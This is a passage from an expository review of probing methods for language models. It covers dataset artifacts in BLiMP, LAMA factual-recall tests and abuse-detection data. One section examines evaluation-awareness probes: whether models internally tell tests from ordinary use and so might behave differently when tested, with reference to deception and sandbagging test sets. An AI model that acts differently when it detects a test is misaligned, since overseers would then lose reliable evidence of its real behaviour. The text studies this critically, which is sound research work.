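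In *Sentence Ambiguity, Grammaticality and Complexity Probes*, Bhattacharya, Zouhar and Bojar (2022) trained an MLP with 100 hidden units to label single sentences as acceptable or unacceptable, using vectors from each layer of BERT and GPT-2. For comparison, they gave the classifier TF-IDF features instead, which are word counts with more weight on words that occur in fewer sentences. These features contain no word order and nothing from a language model.

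Word counts alone were nearly perfect on most of the semantic tasks, which include the rug sentences, and did well on many of the others. Only 7 of the 26 syntactic tasks resisted them. How far word counts can get depends on how the two sentences of a pair differ:

| Acceptable | Unacceptable | What word counts reveal |
|---|---|---|
| There was a rug disappearing. | There was every rug disappearing. | The label, because "every" is always wrong in this template |
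| Raymond is selling this sketch. | Raymond is selling this sketches. | Nothing from single words, if "these sketches" and "these sketch" also occur |
| Which bikes is John fixing? | Which is John fixing bikes? | Nothing, because both sentences have the same words |

In the rug task, a probe can label any sentence containing "every" as unacceptable and always be right, whatever noun and verb the program puts in the other slots. The rule fails when the template changes. The probe would wrongly reject "Every rug was disappearing" and wrongly accept "There was a rugs disappearing."

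The word "every" predicts the label by itself only because the dataset's builders put all of the task's sentences in a "there was" template, so the correlation is an artifact. The word still matters to the grammar, since replacing it with "a" repairs the sentence.

The quantifier pairs are much harder without labelled training data. Warstadt and colleagues report that individual people picked the acceptable sentence 86.6% of the time. GPT-2 gave it the higher probability in 71.3% of the pairs, and a 5-gram model, which predicts each word from the previous four, did so in 53.5%. If a classifier that ignores word order scores far higher than these after training, it has probably learned the template.

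In the table's second row, as with hypernym pairs, a classifier that adds up a score for each word can't correctly label all four combinations of "this" or "these" with "sketch" or "sketches". A classifier with a hidden layer could learn the combinations, but the word-count version still failed on some of the morphological tasks.

The tasks where word counts did poorly are more informative about the networks. On the seven syntactic tasks among these, accuracy with BERT's vectors rose steeply from the second layer when Bhattacharya and colleagues averaged the token vectors, and from the third when they used only the vector for the special classification token. BERT therefore seems to combine words in its early layers in a way that separates the two kinds of sentence. Accuracy with GPT-2's vectors did not rise in the same way.

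Their conclusion that template-based datasets such as BLiMP are unsuitable for probing is too broad, since their own baseline identifies tasks where single words don't predict the label. A task that passes this baseline can still be unsuitable, because a probe can learn a rule about word order that works only in one template.

Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition*, describe a rule that solves all six of BLiMP's tasks on subject–verb agreement, which is to make the verb agree with the first noun. In four of the tasks, the subject stands right next to the verb. In the other two, another noun comes between them, but the subject is always the first noun. The rule fails on a sentence like "Near the gardens the dog barks", where the first noun is plural and the subject is singular.

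Simple patterns can also be enough when BLiMP is used as intended, to compare sentence probabilities. This prevents a classifier from memorizing labels, but it doesn't make the sentences more varied. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues trained two 5-gram models on speech to children, one using words and the other only parts of speech, and compared them with BabyBERTa, a small transformer trained on the same material. At least one of the 5-gram models beat BabyBERTa on about a third of the 67 tasks (the paper gives both 21 and 23).

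*Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values* (2024) also trains a classifier on BLiMP, giving it two sentences from one task and training it to pick the grammatical one. Seeing both sentences doesn't remove the cue, because in the rug task the classifier can pick the one without "every".

### Ambiguity and complexity

The same baseline led Bhattacharya and colleagues to doubt their probe for ambiguous sentences, which did not use templates. They took 461 image captions that another team had collected for their ambiguous verbs, such as "A metal artwork displays a clock in the middle of a floor", and 461 random captions from the same large collection. Probes on multilingual BERT consistently beat 50%, but so did word counts, by about as much. In two examples they report, Bhattacharya and colleagues got 75% and 58% from the probes, 9.2 and 8 points below the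 word-count classifier. (The two implied baselines, 84% and 66%, are far apart for the same captions. The number of words the baseline could use varied, which might explain it.)

"Man" and "woman" were among the words most indicative of an unambiguous caption. Bhattacharya and colleagues suggest that these words resolve who is meant, but the reason may instead be that captions selected for their verbs describe different scenes from random ones. Either way, a probe that does no better than word counts provides no evidence that the network represents ambiguity. Bhattacharya and colleagues go further and propose that the network doesn't encode ambiguity in an accessible way, but the probe's failure is weak evidence for this because 922 sentences are few for a probe on vectors with 768 entries.

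Two of their probes for complex sentences did much better than word counts. Twenty people rated each sentence from 1 to 7, and the researchers split the English sentences at the average into 592 complex and 592 simple ones. The two probes scored 86% and 83%, 38 and 35 points above the word-count baseline. The baseline therefore scored about 48%, no better than guessing.

The complex sentences averaged 24.84 words and the simple ones 13.95, and Bhattacharya and colleagues acknowledge that length alone could account for the result. If the lengths in each group were roughly normal with a standard deviation of 6 words, a cut-off at 19.4 words would classify about 82% of the sentences correctly, almost as many as the probes did. The TF-IDF baseline was a poor check for length, because TF-IDF vectors are usually scaled to unit norm, which removes most of the information about it. A classifier given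 only the number of words would have been a better check.

Length may well be part of what people mean by complexity, so it isn't necessarily an artifact here. But it still limits the claim, because a probe that measures only length would classify a long shopping list as complex and miss a short sentence with several nested clauses. The paper's conclusion that networks represent complexity more accessibly than ambiguity may also partly reflect how accessibly they represent length.

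Plots of the vectors don't settle such questions. *t-SNE* draws vectors with hundreds of entries as points on a plane, keeping neighbours together where possible. Bhattacharya and colleagues saw no clusters for one of their complexity probes, although it scored 83%. They also produced clusters on purpose. They found the two vectors from opposite classes that were furthest apart, then plotted only the half of each class that lay closest to its own vector of the pair or furthest from the other. The ambiguous and unambiguous captions then formed separate groups, although a probe on the full set scored only 58%.

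### Telling tests from ordinary use

In datasets for probing *evaluation awareness*, the labels come with different formats. Developers test language models before release and assume that the models will behave similarly in ordinary use, but a model that recognised a test might behave differently in it. Asking a model whether it is being tested already suggests a test, so researchers look for the distinction in its activations instead. Many test questions have numbered options or other fixed layouts, while users mostly write free-form requests, so a probe can separate the two by layout.

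Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, reported that Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct internally represents the distinction between evaluation and deployment. They trained their preferred probe on 203 questions such as "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM evaluation?", each paired with the answers yes and no. They subtracted the average activation for one answer from the average for the other to get the probe's direction. To score a prompt, they averaged its tokens' projections onto that direction. Both kinds of training example had the same format, so the probe could not have learned to separate them by format.

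The probe then separated test prompts from deployment prompts with an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.584 for prompt length alone, 0.598 for the number of special characters and 0.517 for a random direction. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that the probe had learned meaningful features and did not simply exploit spurious correlations.

The two text baselines support a weaker claim than that, because each uses only one number, and the prompts could also be told apart by layout, topic or wording. A classifier trained on word counts would have been a much stronger check. The researchers also picked the best of 80 layers using the same dataset, which raises the probe's score somewhat.

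Some of their own observations suggest that format mattered. Prompts that the probe classified as tests often had more structured or formatted elements. The probe also misclassified some user-style prompts that look like questions from a maths benchmark, such as a request to find the non-repeating elements in an array.

Nguyen and colleagues also applied the probe to four datasets designed to test for deception. It flagged 100% of the insider-trading prompts as tests, 94.2% of the prompts about deliberate underperformance, 80.59% of the role-playing prompts and 37.04% of the prompts in a set called AI Liar. They took this as a sign that current deception tests look artificial to models, and suggested that AI Liar scored lowest because its prompts are concise and resemble real situations. But the underperformance prompts contain multiple-choice questions with instructions for formatting the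 answer, so the probe could have flagged them because of their layout.

### Crossing context with format

To separate the two explanations, somebody needs tests that look like conversation and user requests that look like tests. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, assembled both. Her *2×2 design* has four groups of prompts, one for each combination of context and format:

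- Tests in benchmark format come from MMLU and ARC, which mostly contain multiple-choice questions, and from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.
- User requests in casual format are the opening messages of conversations in ShareGPT, a collection of chats with ChatGPT.
- User requests in benchmark format are ShareGPT messages that another language model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrote as multiple-choice questions or maths problems. She used only messages that suited such a format.
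- Tests in casual format are the first lines of dialogues from MuTual, a dataset for testing reasoning about conversations.

She trained logistic-regression probes on the last token's activation in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. She trained the standard probe only on ordinary benchmark questions and ordinary user requests, as in much earlier work. The original benchmark questions had a median length of 248 characters and the ShareGPT messages only 113, so she sampled messages to give both groups nearly the same length distribution, with 1,076 prompts each. She trained a second version, the paired probe, on all four groups.

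| Context and format | Source | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test, benchmark | MMLU, ARC, GSM8K | 98.8 | 98.5 |
| Test, casual | MuTual | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Use, casual | ShareGPT | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Use, benchmark | ShareGPT, rewritten | 94.5 | 7.2 |

(Percentage of prompts that each probe classified as tests, at layer 24.)

The standard probe classified 94.5% of the rewritten user requests as tests and none of the casual test prompts. The result was almost the same at every layer Devbunova lists. When DeepSeek-V3 made the requests formal and impersonal but left them free-form, the probe classified almost none as tests. The probe therefore responded much more to the benchmark layout than to the tone.

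Some of the first rewrites included an answer to the question. The probe flagged only 55–70% of the multiple-choice rewrites with these answers in place, and 94–95% after Devbunova removed the answers. The answers had made the prompts look less like the original benchmark questions, which don't include answers. Since the probe reads only the last token, a change at the end of the prompt could easily have had a large effect.

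The rewritten requests count as ordinary use only because they began as user messages. Once a message has been turned into a question with four options, the text may contain little sign that a user wanted help, so a person or a model might reasonably guess that it was a test. The 94.5% result shows that the probe doesn't track a prompt's true origin, but there are two possible explanations. The model's activations might reflect only the layout, or the model might infer from the layout that it is being tested. Devbunova doesn't claim that models lack evaluation awareness, only that these probes fail to isolate it.

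### Did the paired probe learn the context?

Devbunova interprets the fall from 94.5% to 7.2% as a sign that the paired probe learned the underlying concept of a test. Other explanations are possible because she tested the probe on a held-out 20% of the pooled data, so the test prompts were new but came from the same four sources as the training prompts.

Suppose the activations contain one readable number for each source, equal to 1 for prompts from that source and 0 for the others. A linear probe can give a weight of +1 to the numbers for the benchmark questions and the MuTual lines, and −1 to those for the two ShareGPT groups. It then classifies every held-out prompt correctly without detecting whether a prompt is a test in general. Balancing format against context ensures that format alone can't predict the label, but the combination of format and source still can.

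Many features could identify a text's source. DeepSeek-V3 wrote one group of texts, so its phrasing and the fixed headings in its multiple-choice questions could distinguish that group from the original benchmarks. The MuTual lines are scripted dialogue, while the ShareGPT messages are requests to a chatbot. Devbunova matched lengths only for the two groups in the standard contrast. The rewritten requests are slightly longer, and the MuTual lines are naturally shorter.

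The perfect score on MuTual is particularly suspicious. She kept only the first line of each dialogue and left out the rest of the task, so these prompts, which she calls an approximation, may contain nothing that marks them as a test. A probe that identifies all of them correctly has more likely learned to recognise lines from MuTual than to detect tests.

Devbunova's experiment on safety benchmarks comes closest to testing the probes on new sources. She ran both probes on 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, which researchers use to test whether models comply with harmful requests. All of these prompts are tests, but neither probe flagged any of them. She therefore warns against using the probes as general safety monitors. The result also counts against the claim that the paired probe learned the concept of a test, although many of these prompts resemble something a malicious user might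 write, so the text alone may not show that they are tests.

A stronger experiment would hold out whole sources. It could also have DeepSeek-V3 rewrite benchmark questions as casual requests, so that both contexts included text by the same model. Devbunova's results don't directly refute the probe from Nguyen and colleagues, because Devbunova used only linear probes and one model with 8 billion parameters, while Nguyen and colleagues used a different kind of training data and a model almost nine times as large. But the results do show that high probe accuracy on benchmark questions and user chats can't establish evaluation awareness.

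### Probes from matched pairs

Another way to remove format from the training data is to write two versions of each prompt that differ only in who is asking. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, used 16 such pairs, with phrases like "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". The two versions match in style, length and topic. The probe's direction is the average difference between the two versions' activations at the last token.

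Heidari and colleagues used matched pairs to find a probe direction and tested it on six models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. For each model, the probe at the best layer had an AUROC above 0.7 at separating WildChat, a collection of real user messages, from MASK, an honesty test that pressures a model to say something it believes to be false. They argue that a direction from matched pairs is unlikely to reflect surface features of the datasets.

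The pairs keep format out of the training data, but not out of the test data. Heidari and colleagues acknowledge that WildChat and MASK also differ in topic, style and length. A direction learned from "real user" and "AI evaluator" could partly overlap with one for formality or role-play, and that overlap might separate the datasets. The random directions they used as a control stayed near 0.5. This rules out the possibility that almost any direction would separate the prompts, but a direction for style still might.

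For Nemotron, their largest model, the last-token probe worked only in the earliest layers. When they averaged over all tokens, the middle layers separated WildChat from MASK with an AUROC of about 0.3, so the probe tended to rank the test prompts as more like ordinary use. A threshold set on GSM8K and TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common falsehoods, therefore sorted prompts the wrong way on MASK. This is a reason to doubt that the direction recorded whether the model thought it was being tested, because if it did, different benchmarks should fall on the same side.

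The probe's score was also a poor predictor of whether a model would mention being tested. Across 1,000 MASK prompts, its rank correlation with another model's rating of such mentions stayed below 0.19 at every layer, and for four of the six models the highest correlation was below that of random directions. Adding the direction to the activations made three of the four steered models mention evaluation more often, with peak increases of about 0.2 to 1.5 on a scale from 0 to 3. The fourth gave irregular results and many empty answers. So the direction can affect what a model writes, as one might expect given that it was built with the word "evaluator", but this doesn't show that benchmark prompts naturally produce the same signal.

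*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found strong probe signals in 35 open-weight models. But in three models, steering with the probe's direction at a single layer changed the behavioural measure by at most 0.017 on the AUROC scale. The paper suggests that steering has to cover several layers to have an effect. Alternatively, the probe may rely on features, such as format, that have little influence on the behaviour.

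Directions from contrasting pairs can also fail on a different measure of evaluation awareness. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses a model that researchers have given a behaviour in order to study it. The probes have to predict whether the model will produce a particular marker, not whether a prompt comes from a test. Four directions from contrasting pairs had median AUROCs of 0.45 to 0.56 across four datasets, and all four directions were below chance on WildChat. But one of them reached 0.931 on a single reasoning benchmark, so testing it only there would have made it look very effective.

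## Templates and guessable answers in probes of factual recall

Researchers also use templates to test whether a language model has stored facts, such as where Dante was born. The model fills in a blank in a sentence, and researchers usually don't train a classifier. But the correct answers still come from a dataset, and many are easy to guess.

### Facts as fill-in sentences

The best-known test of this kind is LAMA, which Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* It stores each fact as a *triple* of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Dante, born in, Florence). The test works as follows:

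1. Write one template by hand for each relation, such as "S was born in O".
2. Insert the subject and leave the object blank, as in "Dante was born in ____".
3. Have the model rank about 21,000 words as candidates for the blank.
4. Count the answer as correct if the object comes first.

T-REx, the largest part of LAMA, is named after the collection it comes from and has 34,039 facts about 41 relations in Wikidata, a public database. BERT-large, the bigger of the two original BERT models, got an average of 32.3% right across the relations. Petroni and colleagues regarded such scores as a lower bound on the factual knowledge stored in a model, because a better template might retrieve facts that theirs had missed.

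To fill the blank, BERT computes a vector h at that position and turns Wh + b into a probability for each word. A linear probe with one label per word does the same kind of calculation, but here W and b come from BERT's pretraining. LAMA has no training set, so nothing can memorize its labels. A correct answer also shows that the information reaches the model's output, which a probe's success doesn't. However, LAMA and linear probes both give credit for any answer that matches the dataset, so both can reward the same guess.

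### One answer for every subject

Suppose a dataset lists the birthplaces of 1,000 people, and 600 of them were born in the same city. A model that always names that city scores 60% without using the subjects at all, and so does a probe that always predicts that label. Now suppose another model has stored the birthplaces of a share k of the people, spread evenly over the answers, and names the common city for everyone else. Its score is

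s = k + (1 − k) · 0.6

A score of 72% then requires only k = 0.3.

*Factual Probing Is [MASK]* (Zhong, Friedman and Chen, 2021) reports that French is the answer to 60% of LAMA's questions about native languages, and Antarctica to 72% of those about continents. BERT-base scored 72.2% on native languages with LAMA's template. That would mean it had stored about 30% of the answers only if it guessed French whenever it didn't know, and a model that has never seen the dataset has no particular reason to do that.

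Petroni and colleagues included a baseline that always gives the most common answer for a relation. It takes that answer from the test data, so no other constant answer can do better.

| Type of relation | Example | Most common answer | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each subject has its own answer | Capital of | 1.8 | 74.5 |
| Many subjects share an answer | Place of birth | 23.9 | 34.2 |
| A subject can have several answers | Shares a border with | 22.0 | 24.3 |
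| All 41 relations | | 22.0 | 32.3 |

(Accuracy in percent on the T-REx facts.)

BERT's results for capitals are good evidence of recall, since giving the same answer every time would rarely be right there. On relations with several possible answers, BERT leads the baseline by only about 2 points. The two may still get different questions right, so the small lead doesn't show that BERT guesses in the same way as the baseline.

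### Names that suggest the answer

A model can also guess differently for each subject. Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019), in *E-BERT*, asked BERT-base for the native languages of five French-speaking actors. It answered French for Jean Marais, but Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, Spanish for Sylvia Lopez, English for Annick Alane and Albanian for Orane Demazis. All but Albanian are reasonable guesses from the names.

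A harder version of LAMA, made to measure how much guessing answers from names helps, applies two filters. The first deletes every question whose answer appears in the subject's name, such as who makes the Apple Watch. This removes 12% of all questions and 81% of those about manufacturers. The second uses BERT to predict which language, city or country a person's first name and surname each suggest, and deletes the question if the correct answer is among the top three predictions for either name. This removes 58% of the questions about native languages.

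They also tested a version of BERT that receives a vector for the person or thing in place of the name, so it can't use the name's spelling. Another system had learned these vectors from Wikipedia's text and links.

| System | All questions | After the first filter | After both filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 29.2 | 22.3 | 20.2 |
| BERT-large | 30.6 | 24.6 | 23.0 |
| BERT-base with vectors instead of names | 29.1 | 29.2 | 28.2 |
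| BERT-base with vectors and names | 36.2 | 32.6 | 31.1 |

(Accuracy in percent, averaged over relations.)

The version without names lost only about 1 point, so the remaining questions aren't much harder in general. BERT-base lost 9 points, probably mostly because it could no longer use the names. The second filter exaggerates this effect somewhat, because it selects questions by BERT's associations and so also deletes facts that BERT had stored but could also have guessed. But the first filter doesn't use BERT, and it accounts for 6.9 of the 9 points.

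### Sentences without a subject

A template can favour some answers even when the subject's name is removed. In *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) blanked out the subject as well as the object, so BERT-large had to complete, for example, a sentence stating only that somebody was born somewhere. They compared the probability it gave each answer with how often it gave that answer when the subjects were present. The correlation was above 0.6 for more than half of the relations.

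A second dataset, WIKI-UNI, covers the same 41 relations, but every answer is equally common within a relation. If BERT's answers depended mainly on the facts, they should have been much more varied on this dataset than on the first.

| | LAMA | WIKI-UNI |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that share the most common correct answer | 22.0 | 1.7 |
| Questions to which BERT gave its own most common answer | 31.1 | 27.1 |
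| Questions that BERT answered correctly | 30.4 | 16.5 |

(Percent, averaged over relations.)

BERT gave its most common answer for each relation nearly as often on WIKI-UNI, where that answer could be right for only about 1.7% of the questions. It therefore gave a relation's most common answer and was wrong on at least 25% of WIKI-UNI questions.

Cao and colleagues' conclusion that BERT's earlier scores mainly measured how well the templates fitted the dataset's answers seems too strong, given their own figures. BERT beat the best constant answer by about 8 points on LAMA and by almost 15 on WIKI-UNI, so the subject must have influenced many of the correct answers. That influence could have come from the spelling of the subject's name, though, and the two datasets contain different facts, so the 15 points don't measure how much BERT had stored.

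### Prompts trained on other facts

Some of LAMA's templates are awkward. The one for citizenship produces "Jens Evensen is ____ citizen", where the expected answer is "Norway". BERT-base answered "Danish", which fits the grammar better, and it got none of the citizenship questions right. Failures like this seemed to support reading LAMA scores as a lower bound on what a model knows, so researchers looked for better prompts.

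In *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019) found candidate prompts by mining and paraphrasing text, then chose among them using facts outside LAMA. Accuracy rose from 31.1% to 39.6%, which they called a tighter lower bound on what the model knows. But some successful prompts expressed the wrong relation. Cao and colleagues found that "x was born in y" scored 40.3% when used to test where people worked, while "x used to work in y" scored 11.0%. The answers that the first prompt made most likely were much closer to the dataset's most common answers than the second prompt's were.

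Zhong and colleagues extended the search with OptiPrompt, which replaces the template's words with vectors. Gradient descent adjusts these vectors on 800 training facts for each relation, while BERT's weights stay fixed. Accuracy on LAMA rose to 48.6%, even though none of the training facts appear in it.

To find out whether BERT had stored that many more facts, they trained the same kind of prompt on a BERT with random weights. On a slightly smaller version of LAMA, the random model scored 19.9% and the pretrained model scored 50.8%. The random model had not been pretrained on any text, so all of its correct answers came from the facts used to train the prompt. Most of them were the most common answer for the relation. A trained prompt can apparently push the vector at the blank towards one word, whatever the subject.

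The training facts also contain subtler patterns. Zhong and colleagues fitted a Naive Bayes classifier to the words in the subjects' names, without any language model. It scored 24.6% overall and 62.0% on manufacturers. It learned, for example, that an organization with "football" in its name probably belongs to FIFA.

The difference between the pretrained model's score of 50.8 and the random network's 19.9 doesn't measure how much the pretrained model recalled. The pretrained model may have stored some of the facts that the random network guessed, and a prompt may also exploit the training facts better when the network is pretrained. AutoPrompt, an earlier method that searches for ordinary tokens instead of vectors, got nothing right on the random network. On the pretrained one, its prompts for six relations produced the most common training answer more than 95% of the time. Small changes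 in wording can also push a model toward one answer. Adding "a" to the end of "has the position of" raised the share of "bishop" among BERT's answers from 9.5% to 50.9%, although "bishop" was correct only 27.3% of the time.

Zhong and colleagues therefore divided LAMA into easy and hard facts. A fact was easy if Naive Bayes predicted it correctly, or if a BERT with randomly initialized weights or word vectors did so after being trained on the training facts.

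| Prompts | Easy facts | Hard facts |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA's templates | 41.5 | 24.3 |
| Mined and paraphrased | 47.0 | 25.6 |
| AutoPrompt | 68.2 | 26.7 |
| OptiPrompt | 75.6 | 33.0 |

(Accuracy in percent, BERT-base.)

Almost all of AutoPrompt's gain over the handwritten templates is on easy facts. OptiPrompt gains 34 points on these and 9 on the hard ones, so it probably retrieves some facts that the templates missed. Zhong and colleagues caution that the hard facts may still be predictable from patterns that their classifiers didn't find. *Give Me the Facts!* (2023), a survey of this research, suggests that optimized prompts may also do better because they resemble the pretraining text more closely. In that case, the extra correct answers could be genuine recall.

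### Does a good guess count as knowledge?

Guessing well from names is arguably a kind of knowledge. BERT had to learn from text that "Ceccaldi" sounds Italian and that people with Italian names often speak Italian. A person who used this in a quiz would be drawing on real knowledge. Information from names is also useful, since the best system in the *E-BERT* experiments had both the names and the entity vectors.

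The reply is right about what BERT has learned, but it supports a different claim. A correct answer for Jean Marais is evidence that BERT associates his name with French, but much weaker evidence that it has stored a fact about him in particular. The two claims lead to different predictions for Ceccaldi. Hypernym probes that only recognised prototypical hypernyms had a similar problem. If the goal is to test for stored facts about individuals, the informative questions are those where the name suggests the wrong answer.

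The reply also depends on where the information came from. Name associations come from pretraining, so they do belong to the model. A random network's correct answers come entirely from the facts used to train the prompt. Answers like "Antarctica" are clearly artifacts, because no one would learn from ordinary text that 72% of places are there. That figure reflects which places the dataset's builders happened to include.

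### The same fact in different words

If a model has stored a fact and can retrieve it reliably, rewording the question shouldn't change the answer. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* with ParaRel, a set of 328 templates for 38 of LAMA's relations. For example, "Homeland originally aired on ____" and "Homeland premiered on ____" should get the same answer. They let the models choose only among objects that occur with the relation, which makes the task easier. They measured consistency on the 31 relations where each subject has a single correct answer.

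| Model | Correct with LAMA's template | Pairs of paraphrases with the same answer | Correct with every paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 48.1 | 61.1 | 29.5 |
| RoBERTa-large | 43.2 | 56.3 | 22.5 |
| Always the most common object | 23.1 | 100 | 23.1 |

(Percent, averaged over relations.)

BERT-large beats the constant answer by 25 points with one template, but by about 6 points when it has to be right with every paraphrase. By that measure, RoBERTa-large does slightly worse than the constant answer.

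That standard is harsh, because a single awkward template can make a model fail. BERT-large correctly completed "Adriaan Pauw was born in ____" with "Amsterdam", but it answered "Madagascar" when the template was "is native to" and "Luxembourg" when it was "is a ____-born person". The last two templates may favour countries. Counting a fact as stored if any paraphrase retrieves it gives 65.7% for BERT-large, but this standard is too generous, because eight independent guesses with a 10% chance each would include at least one correct answer 57% of the time.

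Consistency isn't evidence of knowledge by itself, since a model that always gives the same answer is also consistent. BERT-large wrongly named Microsoft as the maker of Yahoo! Messenger in all three wordings that Elazar and colleagues list. Even on facts that it never got right, its answers agreed for 48.1% of the pairs of paraphrases. When Elazar and colleagues trained BERT-base only to give the same answer to paraphrases, its consistency rose from 58.2% to 80.8% while its accuracy fell from 45.6% to 16.9%.

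They also examined BERT's last-layer vectors at the blank, which grouped mostly by template rather than by subject. A probe trained on them could therefore easily detect the template. For most of the models, how strongly the vectors grouped had almost no correlation with consistency, so the most visible differences between vectors need not be the ones that determine the answer.

Nearly all of these results come from BERT and similar models, which use the text on both sides of a blank. Most current language models predict text from left to right, and *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024) warns that fill-in tests can underestimate what they recall. Researchers can put the blank at the end of the sentence, ask a question instead, or examine the model's vectors.

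### Linear maps from subjects to answers

Hernandez, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, looked at the vectors. They worked mainly with GPT-J, a left-to-right model with 6 billion parameters. For each relation, they looked for a single linear map from the subject's vector s, taken from a middle layer, to the final vector that the model uses to predict the object:

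LRE(s) = βWs + b

They computed W from the model itself rather than training this map on labels. W is the average rate, over eight example facts, at which the final vector changes with each entry of s. The vector b is the average difference between the final vector and Ws, and β, which is 2.25 for GPT-J, corrects for W's tendency to underestimate the change.

They tested the maps in two ways. *Faithfulness* is how often the map and the model predict the same word for a new subject. For *causality*, they used the inverse of the map to calculate a change to s that should replace one answer with another, then checked whether the model's answer changed. For example, a change to the vector for Miles Davis should make the model predict that he plays the guitar instead of the trumpet.

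They tried 47 relations and kept only the facts that GPT-J got right, about half of the 11,089 they had collected. Average faithfulness was 59% and average causality 81%. Results varied widely across relations, and no linear method reached more than 6% faithfulness for the names of companies' chief executives.

Shared answers could explain part of the fit. Answers were often repeated even though the test subjects were new, because there are only a few sports and continents. Apart from a normalization step, the model scores each word linearly from the model's final vector, so the map amounts to a linear classifier with one label per word. It could succeed by separating basketball players from footballers, as an ordinary probe might, without capturing anything more general about the relation.

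If β is 0, the map ignores the subject and always gives the answer in b, but average faithfulness is still 17%. The increase from 17% to 59% therefore depends on the subject. Hernandez and colleagues report the 17% as part of their search for the best β, not as a baseline, but it can serve as a baseline for constant answers. The best constant answer would probably score higher, since b need not favour the most common object.

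Another possibility is that b supplies the answer type, for example by making all cities likely, and W only has to choose among them. Cao and colleagues found that adding example facts to BERT's prompts helped mainly by indicating the type of answer. Hernandez and colleagues compared their maps with adding a fixed vector to s, which could also supply the type, and the fixed vector did much worse. But when a relation has few possible answers, knowing the type gives good odds of guessing the right one. The maps failed most clearly when the answers were names of people or companies. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that the model can't encode so many possible answers linearly, but the same pattern would appear if the maps did well on other relations because many subjects share an answer.

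The results for capitals are the best evidence that the maps capture more than shared answers and types. Each country has its own capital, so no test answer can appear among the examples, and knowing that the answer is a city doesn't help much. Faithfulness was still between 84% and 87% with four different templates, although only 16 countries remained for testing. The causality results also count against a constant answer, because a constant provides no direction in which to change a subject's vector. Shared answers and types therefore probably explain part of the fit for some relations, but not the whole result.

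Guessing from names is harder to rule out. A map is faithful if it agrees with the model, even if the model guessed. Hernandez and colleagues applied the maps to the subject's vector before the first layer, got poor results, and concluded that word identity doesn't explain the fit. But they read subjects at their last token, so before the first layer the vector for "Miles Davis" would contain only the end of the surname. The model could combine the parts of the name later.

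*Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) finds that Ws without b works nearly as well for relations between word forms. Leaving out b removes the most obvious source of a constant answer, but not every source. If the subjects' vectors have a nonzero mean, W turns that mean into the same contribution for every subject.

*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) trains its maps on 80% of the subjects, tests them on the rest and compares them with a baseline that always gives the most common answer. The maps do substantially better than the baseline. At the best layer, their mean reciprocal rank is 0.69 for facts about people and 0.44 for facts about films. This measure is 1 if the correct answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second.

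The paper repeats the analysis on T-REx to rule out artifacts of its own dataset, but most of LAMA's facts come from T-REx, including those with skewed answers and revealing names. The constant baseline controls for the skewed answers. A classifier given only the subjects' names, like the Naive Bayes classifier Zhong and colleagues used, would show how many of the remaining answers can be guessed from the names.

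## Topic words and identity terms in sentiment, toxicity and harmful-request probes

The topic of a text can suggest its label. If most of the abusive posts in a dataset are about football, a classifier can find them by detecting football. A topic is harder to remove than a single telltale word, because dozens of words indicate it.

Much of the evidence comes from classifiers trained directly on text, not from probes on a fixed network. A dataset has the same flaws whichever is trained on it, but a text classifier's errors don't show how badly a probe would do.

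### How sampling ties a subject to a label

Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, cite an estimate that 0.1% to 3% of tweets are abusive. Finding 1,000 abusive tweets by random sampling would therefore mean reading at least 33,000, so dataset builders look where they expect abuse, for instance by searching for keywords.

Suppose a dataset builder collects 1,000 abusive posts from arguments about female football commentators, and 600 of them contain the word "football". She adds 1,000 randomly chosen harmless posts, and 10 of them contain the word. In her dataset, 600 of the 610 posts with "football" are abusive, or 98%. Across the whole platform, only 5% of posts with the word might be abusive.

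Reviews gathered by product type can have the same problem. If 80% of the book reviews in a collection are positive but only 40% of the phone-charger reviews are, "chapter" predicts praise and "cable" predicts a complaint. With equal numbers of book and charger reviews, a probe that detects only the product gets 70% of the labels right. Balancing the labels within each product removes this cue, but balancing them over the whole collection does not.

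Wiegand and colleagues found topic words associated with the abuse label in a set of 16,165 tweets that Waseem and Hovy had collected by keyword. Many of the tweets discuss women in sport. The words with the highest PMI with the abuse label include "commentator", "football" and "announcer". In a set of tweets closer to a random sample, the top ten are nearly all insults and swear words.

A text classifier trained on the Waseem and Hovy data labeled 70% of 500 new tweets containing "football" or "sport" as abusive, although at most 5% were. Even if it flagged every abusive tweet, it must also have flagged about two thirds of the harmless ones.

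Removing 25 such topic words from the dataset lowered the classifier's F1 from 80.5 to 74.7, and removing the 17 search terms instead lowered it to 76.3. Both drops understate the effect of the subject, because the classifier could still use other football words.

Authorship is another cue. One account wrote 99% of the racist tweets in this dataset, and two accounts wrote more than 70% of the sexist ones. A classifier can learn an author's style or favourite subjects, and a random split won't reveal this because the same authors appear in training and test. Wiegand and colleagues suggest limiting the number of posts per author. For a probe, one could also split the data by author, but that is hardly possible when one person wrote nearly all the examples of a label.

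They also trained a classifier on each of six datasets and tested it on the other five.

| Training data | How the builders found posts | F1 on the same dataset | F1 on the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle (Wikipedia) | Near random | 88.2 | 60.3–85.8 |
| Founta (Twitter) | Near random | 87.3 | 61.3–84.7 |
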